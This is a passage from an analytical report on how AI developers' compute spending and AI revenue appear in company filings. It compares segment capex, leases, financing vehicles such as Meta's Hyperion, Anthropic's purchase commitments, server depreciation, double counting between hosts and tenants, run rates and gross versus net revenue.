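| 2025 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 12.7 | 61% |
| January to March 2026 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 7.7 | 76% |
| April to June 2026 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 15.8 | 86% |

The segment's capital expenditure rose again in the third quarter, to $16.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). That brought spending for the first nine months of 2026 to about $40 billion, more than three times the total for all of 2025. SpaceX also renamed the segment Super Intelligence that quarter, so anyone collecting the figures by searching for "AI" will need to search for the new name too.

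These figures surprised analysts who follow the company. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had expected capital expenditure of $48.7 billion before the second-quarter results, but that quarter's pace implied $73.5 billion a year.

The AI figure is clearer than anything the other five companies publish because the segment began as a separate company. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, xAI already had its own data centres, the Colossus sites in Memphis, which it did not share with a search engine or a retail business. Because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX's accounts also include xAI's spending from before the purchase, so the series starts earlier than 2026. The power that the segment's computing equipment is built to draw offers a rough check on the spending figure. It rose from 0.3 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 0.8 a year later, and SiliconANGLE (2026) put it at 1.4 in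 the second quarter of 2026.

The figure includes more than AI spending because the social network X belongs to the segment. X badly distorts the segment's profit figures. The segment lost $4.0 billion in 2023, but SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the S-1, attributes $3.8 billion of impairment that year to the Twitter brand, which lost value when Musk renamed the network. Very little of the loss therefore came from building Grok. X distorts capital expenditure much less. X and xAI together spent under $0.5 billion in 2023, so X's normal needs are probably a small part of the $16 billion the segment now spends each quarter.

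Rented capacity is a bigger problem. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic computing capacity at Colossus for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, at a lower rate at first. SiliconANGLE reported that cloud agreements signed in the second quarter brought in $1.6 billion of the AI segment's $2.56 billion revenue. The Primer Desk found that SpaceX's accounts list an unnamed customer, probably Anthropic, that provided 19.5% of the company's revenue that quarter, or about $1.5 billion, all of it through the AI segment. Another agreement, with Google, was due to start in October at $920 million a month.

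Part of SpaceX's reported AI capital expenditure therefore pays for machines that train and run a competitor's models. No published figure gives the size of that share, and it can change quickly. Either side may end the Anthropic agreement on 90 days' notice, and SpaceX says it could then move the capacity to its own projects. The same chips might run Claude in one quarter and train Grok in the next without affecting capital expenditure in either quarter.

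SpaceX's AI revenue also combines different activities. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributed its third-quarter growth to computing leases, Grok and the purchase of Cursor, a coding tool. SpaceX's filing lists $7.0 billion of the segment's $7.56 billion under "solutions and infrastructure" and the remaining $538 million as advertising. This separates X's advertising fairly well but combines data-centre rent with Grok subscriptions. Cursor cost $60 billion, mostly outside capital expenditure because SpaceX was buying a company rather than equipment. A developer can therefore expand its AI business a great deal through acquisitions without adding much to its capital expenditure.

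SpaceX's rocket launches may be another complication. When SpaceX launches its own Starlink satellites, it adds the launch cost to the value of the satellites instead of recording a sale by the Space segment. It plans to put data centres in orbit and expects to use much of its launch capacity for the AI segment. If it accounts for those launches the same way, AI capital expenditure will include rocket flights at cost, which would make it harder to compare with the cost of a data centre on the ground.

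Readers can also check the AI figure against the balance sheet. At the end of 2025, SpaceX held servers and networking equipment that had cost $22.7 billion and data centre infrastructure that had cost $3.0 billion, before depreciation. Together these rose by $18.5 billion over the year, which is $5.8 billion more than the AI segment's capital expenditure. Some of the difference could come from equipment that SpaceX had received but not paid for, projects that it began in 2024 and finished in 2025, or equipment that somebody else financed. Other segments also own some servers. A company's spending in a year can therefore differ by several billion dollars from the value of the computing equipment it gains that year.

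### The six companies compared

| Company and year of note | Segments | CODM | Capital expenditure by segment? | Closest proxy for AI capital expenditure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Google Services, Google Cloud, Other Bets | Chief executive | No | Company total, about $91 billion |
| Amazon, 2025 | North America, International, AWS | Chief executive | Yes, as additions to property | AWS additions, $96.5 billion |
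| Microsoft, fiscal 2026 | Productivity and Business Processes, Intelligent Cloud, More Personal Computing | Chief executive | No | Company total in the cash flow statement; long-lived assets rose by $103.6 billion |
| Meta, 2025 | Family of Apps, Reality Labs | Chief executive | No | Company total, about $70 billion |
| Oracle, fiscal 2025 | Cloud and license, hardware, services | Chief executive and chief technology officer | No | Company total, about $21 billion |
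| SpaceX, 2025 | Space, Connectivity, AI | Chief executive | Yes | AI segment, $12.7 billion |

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the companies. Amazon's includes ordinary cloud computing, Microsoft's includes company acquisitions and is net of depreciation, and Oracle's covers a year that ended seven months before Amazon's.

### Management or rules?

All six companies follow the same paragraph of the same standard, so different rules can't explain why a reader can see SpaceX's AI spending but not Alphabet's. The companies attribute this difference to how they are managed. That explanation fits Microsoft best, since Microsoft explicitly says its internal reports do not allocate assets to segments. It also fits SpaceX, whose AI business had separate management and buildings before it joined the group.

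It is unclear whether Amazon has to publish the assets and capital expenditure it reports for each segment. Amazon's *Form 10-K* for 2025 describes its segments as reflecting how the company evaluates performance and manages operations, which is the management approach. But its list of what the chief executive, Andy Jassy, regularly reviews for each segment includes sales, operating expenses and operating income, not assets or capital expenditure. Jassy may receive those figures as well, and the list may cover only what he uses to judge profit. If he doesn't receive them, Amazon publishes more than it has to, and the difference between Amazon and Alphabet is partly a decision about disclosure that Amazon could reverse.

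Amazon's businesses also share servers, which it divides by usage, so shared infrastructure does not explain the difference either. Alphabet has at least some of the information it would need to divide the purchases, because it already measures usage to charge its segments for data centres.

Alphabet's wording also leaves room for doubt. Its statement is about how it evaluates its segments, but the rule also covers a capital expenditure figure that the CODM regularly receives and doesn't use for evaluation. Pichai could see such a figure every month and judge his managers entirely on profit, and Alphabet's statement would still be true. Nothing public suggests that he receives such a figure. Microsoft's statement leaves less room for doubt because it covers internal reports in general.

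SpaceX's S-1 is also limited evidence of what Topic 280 requires, because its table of capital expenditure by segment appears in management's discussion of results, which is unaudited. A company can include a table there because investors want it, even if Topic 280 does not require it.

The difference comes from the companies, not the rules, but "how companies are managed" is too generous a description. The difference depends on what information the chief executive receives, how the company words its note, and what it chooses to publish beyond the minimum. Outsiders can see only the last two.

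## Counting compute that capital expenditure leaves out or counts twice

A company can use a data centre without buying it by renting the building or the chips, or by letting a separate company borrow the money and build. Spending under these arrangements mostly doesn't appear under purchases of property and equipment in the company's cash flow statement. One company often buys chips that another rents, so a total that includes both the purchase and the rent counts the same chips twice.

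### Leases

Accountants treat a lease as a finance lease if the tenant in effect buys the asset in instalments, for instance by keeping it for most of its useful life. The tenant records the asset and depreciates it as an owner would, but pays little or no cash at the start, so the cash flow statement does not list the deal as a purchase. Every other lease is an operating lease, and the tenant deducts the rent as an operating expense.

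Microsoft told investors that its capital expenditure in the three months to September 2025 was $34.9 billion, including $11.1 billion of finance leases, mainly for large data centre sites. Its cash flow statement showed only $19.4 billion paid for property and equipment. That is 44% less than the total, partly because of the leases and partly because Microsoft had not yet paid for everything it had received.

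Amazon's figures need a smaller correction. The *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 list $2.9 billion of property and equipment acquired under finance leases, up from $0.9 billion in 2024, and a $10.2 billion increase in property Amazon had received but not paid for. Both should be added to cash capital expenditure but not to Amazon's segment additions, which already include them. Amazon also took on $19.9 billion of assets under operating leases, but only part of that, of unknown size, belongs in an AI total because the leases cover warehouses, offices and shops as well as data centres.

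Until a signed lease begins, a company reports the commitment in a note, not on its balance sheet. At the end of November 2025, Oracle had $248 billion of these commitments, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns the world's AI chips, quotes Oracle telling investors that most of its capital expenditure goes on equipment, because leases cover the land, buildings and power. Oracle pays nothing on those leases until the landlord hands over a finished data centre. Its capital expenditure therefore leaves out most of the cost of the buildings that house its chips.

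The $248 billion should not be added to capital expenditure either, because it is the rent for the whole lease term and includes the landlord's borrowing costs and profit. Spread over 17 years, it comes to about $15 billion a year once every lease has begun, compared with the roughly $35 billion Oracle spent on capital expenditure in the year to November 2025.

### Meta's Hyperion and other financing vehicles

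Hyperion is a data centre campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta moved the project into a joint venture owned 80% by funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, and 20% by Meta. The partners expect to spend about $27 billion on the buildings and on long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, and they raised much of the money by selling bonds to Pimco and other investors. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, and received about $3 billion in return.

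Meta will rent the whole campus when it is ready, on four-year leases with options to extend. Four years of rent would not repay $27 billion, so Meta also gave the joint venture a guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves during that time and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta must pay the difference, up to a cap.

Meta's accounts depend on three judgments about this deal:

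- **Control.** A company must include another entity's assets and debts in its own accounts if it has the power to direct the activities that matter most to that entity's results, along with a significant share of the gains or losses. Meta manages the construction and the property for the joint venture, but concluded that it does not have that power. The campus and the bonds therefore stay out of its balance sheet.
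- **Length of the lease.** A tenant counts an optional extension only if it is reasonably certain to use it. If Meta counts only the first four years, its lease liability will cover only four years of rent, starting when the lease begins.
- **The guarantee.** The lease liability includes a guarantee payment only if the tenant will probably owe it.

The second and third judgments can both follow the rules, although they seem to conflict. If Meta is likely to stay, it should count more years of rent, and if it is likely to leave, it may well owe money under the guarantee. But because "reasonably certain" is a high threshold, a company that put its chance of staying at 60% could leave out the later rent because it was not reasonably certain to stay, and leave out the guarantee because it probably wouldn't leave. The liability would then be far smaller than what Meta is likely to pay in either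 case.

To correct Meta's capital expenditure for Hyperion, a researcher would add the joint venture's spending as construction proceeds, not $27 billion in one year. The researcher would also exclude what Meta spent on the site before October 2025, which its own figures already include. The $27 billion does not cover chips or servers. If Meta buys those itself, they will appear in its ordinary capital expenditure, and the spending missing from its figures will be more for the building than for computing.

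Anthropic's suppliers have used vehicles for the chips as well. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, describes a vehicle that bought chips designed by Google, leases them to Anthropic, and has about $35 billion of debt. Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, guarantees $29 billion of it. The news site Forkast reports a total of $71 billion in vehicles arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, and mentions a preliminary follow-on deal of $36 billion. The two sources agree if Forkast's total already includes that deal. These chips may not appear in the capital expenditure of any of the companies in the previous section, so an industry total has to add them.

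### Purchase commitments

Anthropic rents most of its computing, so its purchase commitments, which are contracts for goods or services it has not yet received, are a better guide to its plans than its own capital expenditure. Its S-1, published in October 2026, left the overall total blank, and journalists who added up the parts got different answers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, arrived at $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases.

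The amendment of 2 November put Anthropic's commitments at $895.4 billion, and Rijo quotes the company's statement that "substantially all" of this is for computing and infrastructure. The total covers purchase agreements and leases, including leases that have not begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the timing used to calculate the yearly averages below.

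| Period | Commitments ($ billion) | Average per year ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 69.8 | 70 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 377.7 | 116 |
| 2031 to 2045 | about 448 | 30 |

The first two rows are the useful ones for anticipating how large Anthropic's models may become. Half of the total falls after 2030, when today's chips will be old.

About $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or getting a permit, or comes with a right to terminate. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by September 2027, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The total leaves out contracts with no fixed price, which Anthropic estimates could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion. One could therefore defend any figure from about $680 billion to $1,070 billion. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion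 Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that a further amendment, filed on 10 November, raised the total to $900.9 billion.

Anthropic owes some of the money whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists at least $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft on those terms. Adding these amounts to the three companies' capital expenditure would count much of the same spending twice, because the companies will buy most of the machines themselves and Anthropic's payments will help them recover the cost.

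### How long servers last

Companies depreciate equipment over a lifetime that management estimates. From January 2025, Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of development in AI. The change added $1.4 billion to its depreciation that year and reduced its net income by $1.0 billion, with most of the effect falling on Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's depreciation rose by $8.1 billion in 2025, so up to a sixth of the rise came from the new estimate rather than from new machines.

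In the same month Meta, by contrast, lengthened the expected life of most of its servers to five and a half years, and forecast that this would reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Part of any difference in profit growth between AWS and Meta's Family of Apps that year therefore came from different estimates of how quickly servers wear out or become obsolete. Either company could be right, since their servers do different work and nobody has run the current generation of AI chips for six years.

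The estimated life of the chips can decide whether a company has to report an AI segment. The invented laboratory's $15 billion loss includes $5 billion of depreciation on $30 billion of chips expected to last six years. If the company expected them to last four years, depreciation would be $7.5 billion and the loss $17.5 billion. In the version of the example where advertising earns $140 billion, the reporting threshold is $16.2 billion, so the loss would exceed it only with the four-year estimate.

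A company has to disclose the effect of a change like Amazon's, but normally only for the period in which it makes the change, even though the effect continues afterwards and grows if the company keeps buying more equipment. A researcher could compare segments fairly by applying one lifetime to all their servers, but would need the original cost of each segment's servers. Companies usually give that cost only for the whole group, if at all.

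### When the host and the tenant both report

Suppose a host buys chips for $30 billion, and a tenant pays $9 billion a year to use them. The rent covers the host's depreciation, electricity and profit. Adding the host's capital expenditure to the tenant's computing expense gives $39 billion in the first year, $9 billion more than the chips cost, and the excess grows with each year of rent.

Anthropic's rental of compute from SpaceX is a real example. The rent of $1.25 billion a month in SpaceX's June prospectus is now out of date. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compares it with the terms in Anthropic's October filing, under which the rent is about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, with a maximum of $120.5 billion over terms that extend into 2029. Neither company can now give its 90 days' notice until January 2027 under one agreement and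 March 2027 under the other.

In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI segment had capital expenditure of $16.4 billion and Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, a total of $26.3 billion. SpaceX disclosed that one customer, "Customer B", supplied 34.5% of its revenue that quarter, or $5.03 billion. Anthropic disclosed $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments. Neither company names the other beside these figures, but Bloomberg reported on 29 October that Customer B is Anthropic. If the two amounts are mostly the same payments, about $5 billion of the total is rent on machines that SpaceX already counted when it bought them.

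Subtracting the $5 billion is only a rough fix. Anthropic used the chips that summer, but SpaceX probably bought them in earlier quarters, so the rent and the purchases belong to different periods. Much of Anthropic's remaining expense is rent to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and a total that includes those companies would count that rent twice too. For an industry total, it is simpler to add up what the owners spend and leave out all rent that companies pay each other. Chips held by financing vehicles then need a separate line.

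A regulator can't use this total to work out how much computing each developer can use. That requires counting rented machines under the tenant instead of the host, and counting them in chips or megawatts, because rents vary too much. In June the agreement covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips for $1.25 billion a month, or roughly $5.30 per chip per hour. Epoch AI assumed $2 to $3 an hour for 2025 when it checked its estimates for another company that rents out chips. The comparison is loose, since prices and chip types differ, but it fits Anthropic's statement that short-term computing costs it significantly more than computing under multi-year contracts. Converting Anthropic's bill into chips at the lower price would give roughly twice the number of machines it actually rented from SpaceX.

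### What the large-customer rule catches

The 10% rule on large customers made this comparison possible. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Customer B's share of SpaceX's revenue had risen from 19.5% a quarter earlier, and that it had overtaken the US government as the largest customer. In the third quarter, Customer B's payments equalled about two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue.

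The disclosure does not include the contract. In May 2026 SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its Anthropic agreements as exhibits to its registration statement. SpaceX replied that they were ordinary business contracts and that it did not substantially depend on them, because it could easily find other customers for the capacity and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors found that no SpaceX filing since the June prospectus names Anthropic. The new price and dates came from Anthropic, which had to describe its suppliers when it went public.

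The threshold is far higher at Amazon, which had revenue of about $717 billion in 2025. A customer would have to pay it nearly $72 billion a year to reach 10%, which is more than the $69.8 billion in commitments to all its suppliers that Anthropic expects to fall due in the year to September 2027.

### Checking the figures against chip sales

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, so researchers can check buyers' accounts against its own. It now reports data centre sales to hyperscale customers separately from sales to everyone else. Before that, it gave a rough percentage in its comments on quarterly results, and the group that percentage covered changed. "Large cloud service providers" made up about 50% of data centre revenue in the quarter ending in July 2025, and "hyperscalers" made up slightly more than 50% in the quarter ending in January 2026. Epoch AI points out that the second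 group includes Meta and the first does not, so the largest buyers' share had fallen.

Nvidia's annual report doesn't name its customers, and the names would help little because many of its direct customers assemble servers for other companies. Nvidia estimates who the final buyers are from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. It attributed 76% of its data centre revenue from customers based in Taiwan to final customers in the United States and Europe.

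Epoch AI estimates the number of chips Nvidia has sold from its total reported revenue and average prices, then divides them among owners. For the hyperscalers, it starts with financial analysts' estimates, adjusts them to fit Nvidia's percentages, and allows for the discount that large buyers get. If hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less than other buyers and make up half the market, each dollar buys them about 3% to 6% more chips than the average price implies. Epoch runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs to get a range.

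The results can be roughly compared with capital expenditure. Epoch notes that $10 billion was about 5% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025, which puts that revenue near $200 billion.

| Company | Epoch's estimated share of Nvidia's data centre sales, 2025 | Implied purchases ($ billion) | Capital expenditure, 2025 ($ billion) | Nvidia's part of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 21% | 42 | 110 | 38% |
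| Meta | 13% | 26 | 72 | 36% |
| Amazon | 9% | 18 | 142 | 13% |
| Alphabet | 9% | 18 | 90 | 20% |
| Oracle | 7–8% | 15 | 35 | 43% |

The $26 billion figure is a better starting point for estimating Meta's minimum AI spending than anything in its segment note. The $26 billion leaves out buildings, power equipment and chips from other makers. The percentages for Amazon and Alphabet are low mainly because both also use chips they design themselves and Amazon builds warehouses.

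But this is not an independent test of Meta's or Oracle's accounts. Epoch raised Meta's share from about 11% to 13% because a lower share would have meant that Nvidia's part of Meta's capital expenditure fell in 2025, which seemed unlikely. It also used Oracle's capital expenditure to set Oracle's share. If either company had misreported its spending, some of the error would have carried over into the estimate. Microsoft's figure is a little stronger, because analysts' estimates and Microsoft's spending implied the same share without an adjustment.

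Epoch's estimates are most precise where a company has published physical quantities. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, stated in its S-1 that it had 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. The increase is 1,472 watts per added chip, including the equipment around it. Epoch used this and similar figures for newer chips to convert CoreWeave's later power disclosures into chip numbers. It estimated that CoreWeave owned the equivalent of 852,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 811,000 to 866,000. As a check, it calculated that the chips should have earned $4.93 billion that year, and CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

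Epoch's estimates have very wide ranges where nobody files accounts. It estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 300,000 to 1.6 million H100s into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Its ranges for the hyperscalers are narrower but depend partly on judgment. For example, it estimates that Meta bought half of the chips sold in 2025 by AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, with a range of 30% to 60%.

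The largest gap for a regulator is that Epoch counts chips by owner, not by user. It credits the Colossus chips to xAI, including those that Anthropic now rents, and does not track cloud rentals. It also leaves out Nvidia's inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, and does not adjust for the weeks or months between a chip's sale and its first use in a data centre. For xAI, it instead estimates chips from the capacity of working data centres, and so tends to count them late. Its comparison therefore slightly understates xAI's compute relative to Microsoft's.

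Financing vehicles make even ownership hard to assign. Epoch treats Colossus 2 as xAI's for simplicity, although outside investors own part of it. In April 2026, Epoch expected Anthropic to buy about 600,000 of Google's chips directly that year, or 10% to 20% of production. If a financing vehicle bought some of those chips and leased them to Anthropic, investors would own chips that Google designed and Anthropic used, and a database with one owner column could list only one of the three.

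## Separating income from running AI models from the cost of developing them

A count of a company's AI chips doesn't show how many are running models for customers and how many are training new ones. To separate the two uses, an outsider needs to know what the company earns from running its models, what it costs to run them, and what it spends on developing new ones. Listed companies publish a fair amount about this revenue, though not always in a usable form, and very little about either cost.

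### How reliable the revenue figures are

Segment revenue is the most reliable figure because Topic 280 governs it and an auditor checks it every year. An auditor also checks annual revenue by product, but the company decides how to group its products. Quarterly figures follow the same accounting rules but are not audited. Run rates follow no accounting standard and are not audited, and companies usually announce them in press releases or on investor calls.

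| Company | Closest figure in the accounts | What else the figure includes | Figure for AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Amazon Web Services (AWS) segment sales | Storage, databases, ordinary computing | Run rate, above $25 billion in the June 2026 quarter |
| Microsoft | Azure revenue | Ordinary cloud computing | Run rate, $37 billion in the March 2026 quarter |
| Alphabet | Google Cloud segment revenue | Ordinary cloud computing, office software | None in the accounts |
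| Meta | Family of Apps segment revenue | Almost entirely advertising | Run rate for AI advertising tools only |
| Oracle | Cloud infrastructure revenue | Ordinary cloud computing | None in the accounts |
| SpaceX | AI segment revenue | Advertising on X, rent from other developers | The segment itself |
| Anthropic | Company revenue | Very little | Company revenue |

Readers can check Amazon's run rate for AWS against its accounts, but not its run rate for AWS's AI business. For the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported AWS sales of $46.0 billion and a run rate of $184 billion, which is the quarter's sales multiplied by four. In its results for the previous quarter, Amazon (2026) announced that AWS's AI business had passed a run rate of $25 billion. If Amazon used the same method, the AI business brought in about $6.25 billion that quarter, or 15% of AWS's $42.2 billion in sales.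 But the accounts don't report the AI business's sales separately, and Amazon didn't define "AI business".

In the same release Amazon also put its chips business above $25 billion. The two figures can't be added to get $50 billion, because a developer that rents Amazon's Trainium chips to build a model could count towards both, and because Amazon also makes Graviton, an ordinary processor that has little to do with AI. In its third-quarter highlights, Amazon reported that the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) handled by Bedrock, the service through which AWS customers use AI models, rose nearly seventeenfold in a year. Bedrock's revenue would be the nearest thing to pure inference income at AWS, but it can't be estimated from a growth multiple without a starting figure.

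Microsoft's annual report for fiscal 2025 divided $281.7 billion of revenue among ten groups of products. The largest, server products and cloud services, brought in $98.4 billion. AI revenue is spread among several of the groups, as it was among the segments, rather than listed as its own group. Microsoft reported total AI revenue separately, as a run rate that grew from $13 billion in the December 2024 quarter to $37 billion in the March 2026 quarter.

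Microsoft then replaced the three segments it reported for fiscal 2026. Since July 2026 it has had two: Agents and Infra, and Devices and Consumer. Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Major Overhaul of its Financial Reporting* quotes the chief executive, Satya Nadella, promising analysts "full transparency of quarterly revenue" for each of the main businesses. In Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, for the three months to September 2026, Agents and Infra had revenue of $76.8 billion, or 83% of the company's total. Because the segment is that large and includes both Azure and the office software, it is almost useless for tracking AI.

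In exchange, investors now get Azure's revenue in dollars every quarter. It was $33.17 billion in the September quarter, up 48% on a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). The Next Web (2026) put it at $29.42 billion for the June quarter and noted that Microsoft had narrowed what counts as Azure, so older growth rates may not be comparable with the new figures. Microsoft still does not disclose Azure's profit, according to eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed* (2026). Investors know less about its cloud profits than before because they no longer get the operating income of Intelligent Cloud, the segment that contained Azure.

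Microsoft also discloses its revenue from OpenAI, which includes the share of OpenAI's own revenue that it pays to Microsoft. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) puts the total at $10 billion in the September quarter, more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices. *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (dasTECHNO, 2026) puts it at $24.1 billion for fiscal 2026. The segment rules probably don't explain this disclosure, because OpenAI supplied about 7% of Microsoft's fiscal 2026 revenue of just over $331 billion, below the 10% threshold for large customers. But Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and American standards require companies to disclose material transactions with related parties.

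An outside analysis reported in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) attributed about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. Calculating that share requires a total for Microsoft's AI revenue, and the only total available is the run rate. At the September quarter's pace, OpenAI alone would pay Microsoft $40 billion a year, more than the run rate of Microsoft's entire AI business six months earlier. Either that business grew very fast over the summer or the run rate excluded some of OpenAI's payments, and Microsoft has not published enough to tell which.

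Cloud companies' AI revenue also combines income from running models with income from developing them. OpenAI rents Microsoft's machines to train models as well as to serve users, so part of Microsoft's AI revenue is OpenAI's development cost. The same is probably true of AWS, where Anthropic and OpenAI have both made large commitments to use Trainium chips. A cloud company's AI revenue could double because its customers were training bigger models, even if nobody outside the industry bought any more AI.

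Copilot would be a better measure, since its customers mostly use finished models. Microsoft gave no sales figure for it in the September quarter, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026), but Nadella said the number of customers using credits under usage-based billing grew by more than 75% during the quarter. A quarter earlier, Microsoft had reported 30 million paid seats. At $30 a month, the list price of the main business version, those seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year. This is only a rough estimate, because large customers negotiate discounts and usage-based billing adds revenue.

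Alphabet does not report AI revenue separately. It splits revenue into search, YouTube advertising, advertising on other sites, subscriptions and devices, cloud, and Other Bets. It reports subscriptions to its Gemini assistant with YouTube Premium and Pixel phones, and counts revenue from the AI summaries above search results as search advertising. In October 2025 Alphabet told investors that revenue from products built on its generative models had more than tripled in a year, but did not give the amount. Herrera noted that Alphabet's cloud business gained and its advertising was weaker in the September 2026 quarter, but AI contributes to both.

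### Why a run rate doesn't reconcile with the accounts

Reconciling two figures means listing every item that makes up the difference between them. Nobody outside the company can do that for an AI run rate, because the run rate depends on a period, a formula and a definition of AI that companies seldom publish.

Suppose a developer earns $1.00 billion in July, $1.20 billion in August and $1.44 billion in September. Its accounts show $3.64 billion in revenue for the quarter, which gives an annual run rate of $14.6 billion when multiplied by four. Multiplying September's revenue by twelve gives $17.3 billion. The developer could use either figure, or get a higher one by multiplying its best week's revenue by 52. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* says that some firms annualise bookings instead of revenue. Bookings are contracts that customers have signed, so they can include money the firm hasn't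 earned yet.

The faster a company grows, the more its run rate exceeds its annual revenue. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, estimates that Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025. Its revenue for the whole year was $4.585 billion. Both figures can be right, since the run rate is based on the last few weeks of the year and the revenue covers all twelve months, but a headline comparing Anthropic's run rate with a rival's annual revenue would make Anthropic look about twice as large as it is.

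Anthropic's listing made it possible to roughly check Sacra's estimates of its annual revenue run rate, which were $65 billion in July 2026 and $80 billion in October. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, or $67.8 billion annualized. That is about what the quarter should average if the run rate was $65 billion near the start and still rising at the end, so Sacra's estimates look reasonable. The check works because nearly all of Anthropic's revenue comes from AI. It wouldn't work for Amazon or Microsoft, since neither publishes quarterly AI revenue.

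What a company counts as AI revenue can matter more than the arithmetic. In October 2025 Meta said that advertisers were spending at an annual rate of more than $60 billion through its fully AI-powered advertising tools, though much of that money would probably have gone to Meta anyway. If all of it counts as AI revenue, Meta had a far larger AI business than OpenAI, whose annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025.

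### Gross and net revenue

Developers sell much of their output through partners, such as a cloud company that offers the model to its own customers. Suppose a customer pays a partner $100 to use a model, the partner keeps $25, and the computing costs the developer $40. The developer makes $35 before other expenses however it does the accounts. But its revenue can appear in two ways:

| | Gross | Net |
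| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's revenue | 100 | 75 |
| Partner's fee, as an expense | 25 | – |
| Computing | 40 | 40 |
| Left over | 35 | 35 |
| Left over as a share of revenue | 35% | 47% |

American accounting rules require a company to report the gross amount if it controls the service before the customer receives it, and the net amount if it doesn't. Evidence of control includes being responsible to the customer when the service fails and setting the price. Because contracts differ, one developer can properly report gross while another with a similar business reports net. In principle only one company can control a given service, but the developer and the partner each decide for themselves, with their own auditors. If both concluded that they were in control, an industry total would count the customer's $100 twice.

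In September 2026 many news reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. Axios reported in October that this was about $20 billion too high because, according to its sources, it counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Counting this way raises OpenAI's total by about 40% for the same customer purchases. It also changes the size of Anthropic's lead. Sacra's October figure of $80 billion for Anthropic is 60% more than OpenAI's revenue if that is $50 billion, but only 14% more if it is $70 billion.

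Because Anthropic counts partner sales in full, its computing expense is a smaller share of revenue than it would be with net reporting. A researcher comparing the two companies' margins first has to convert one company's figures to the other's method, which requires knowing the partners' fees.

### Alphabet's development costs

Alphabet is unusual in showing where part of its model development costs fall in its segment note. It reports costs that it doesn't charge to any segment as "Alphabet-level activities", which include the costs of developing its general AI models. The loss on this line rose from $10.5 billion in 2024 to $16.8 billion in 2025.

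It would be tempting to treat the $6.3 billion increase as the growth in Alphabet's spending on Gemini. But the line also contains:

- other AI research that the businesses share
- corporate costs such as finance, human resources and legal work
- certain fines and legal settlements
- redundancy payments and the cost of giving up offices
- philanthropy
- gains and losses from currency hedges on revenue

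Any of these can change the total. In the second quarter of 2025, for example, Alphabet took a $1.4 billion charge to settle legal claims. If the total includes the whole charge, the settlement accounts for more than a fifth of the year's increase.

Reorganisations also change where development costs are reported. Alphabet told investors in April 2024 that it was moving teams that built large models from Google Research to Google DeepMind, and that their costs would move from Google Services to Alphabet-level activities from the second quarter. This made Google Services look slightly more profitable and the Alphabet-level loss larger, without changing what Alphabet spent. Part of the difference between the 2023 and 2025 figures therefore comes from researchers changing departments.

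Alphabet's AI development spending could be well above $16.8 billion. The segments bear the cost of AI work for their own products, such as fitting Gemini into search, and Alphabet's total research and development expense in 2025 was about $61 billion. Spending could also be below $16.8 billion if the corporate costs were large. SEC staff could ask Alphabet to show the model development cost as a separate reconciling item.

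### Anthropic's computing expense

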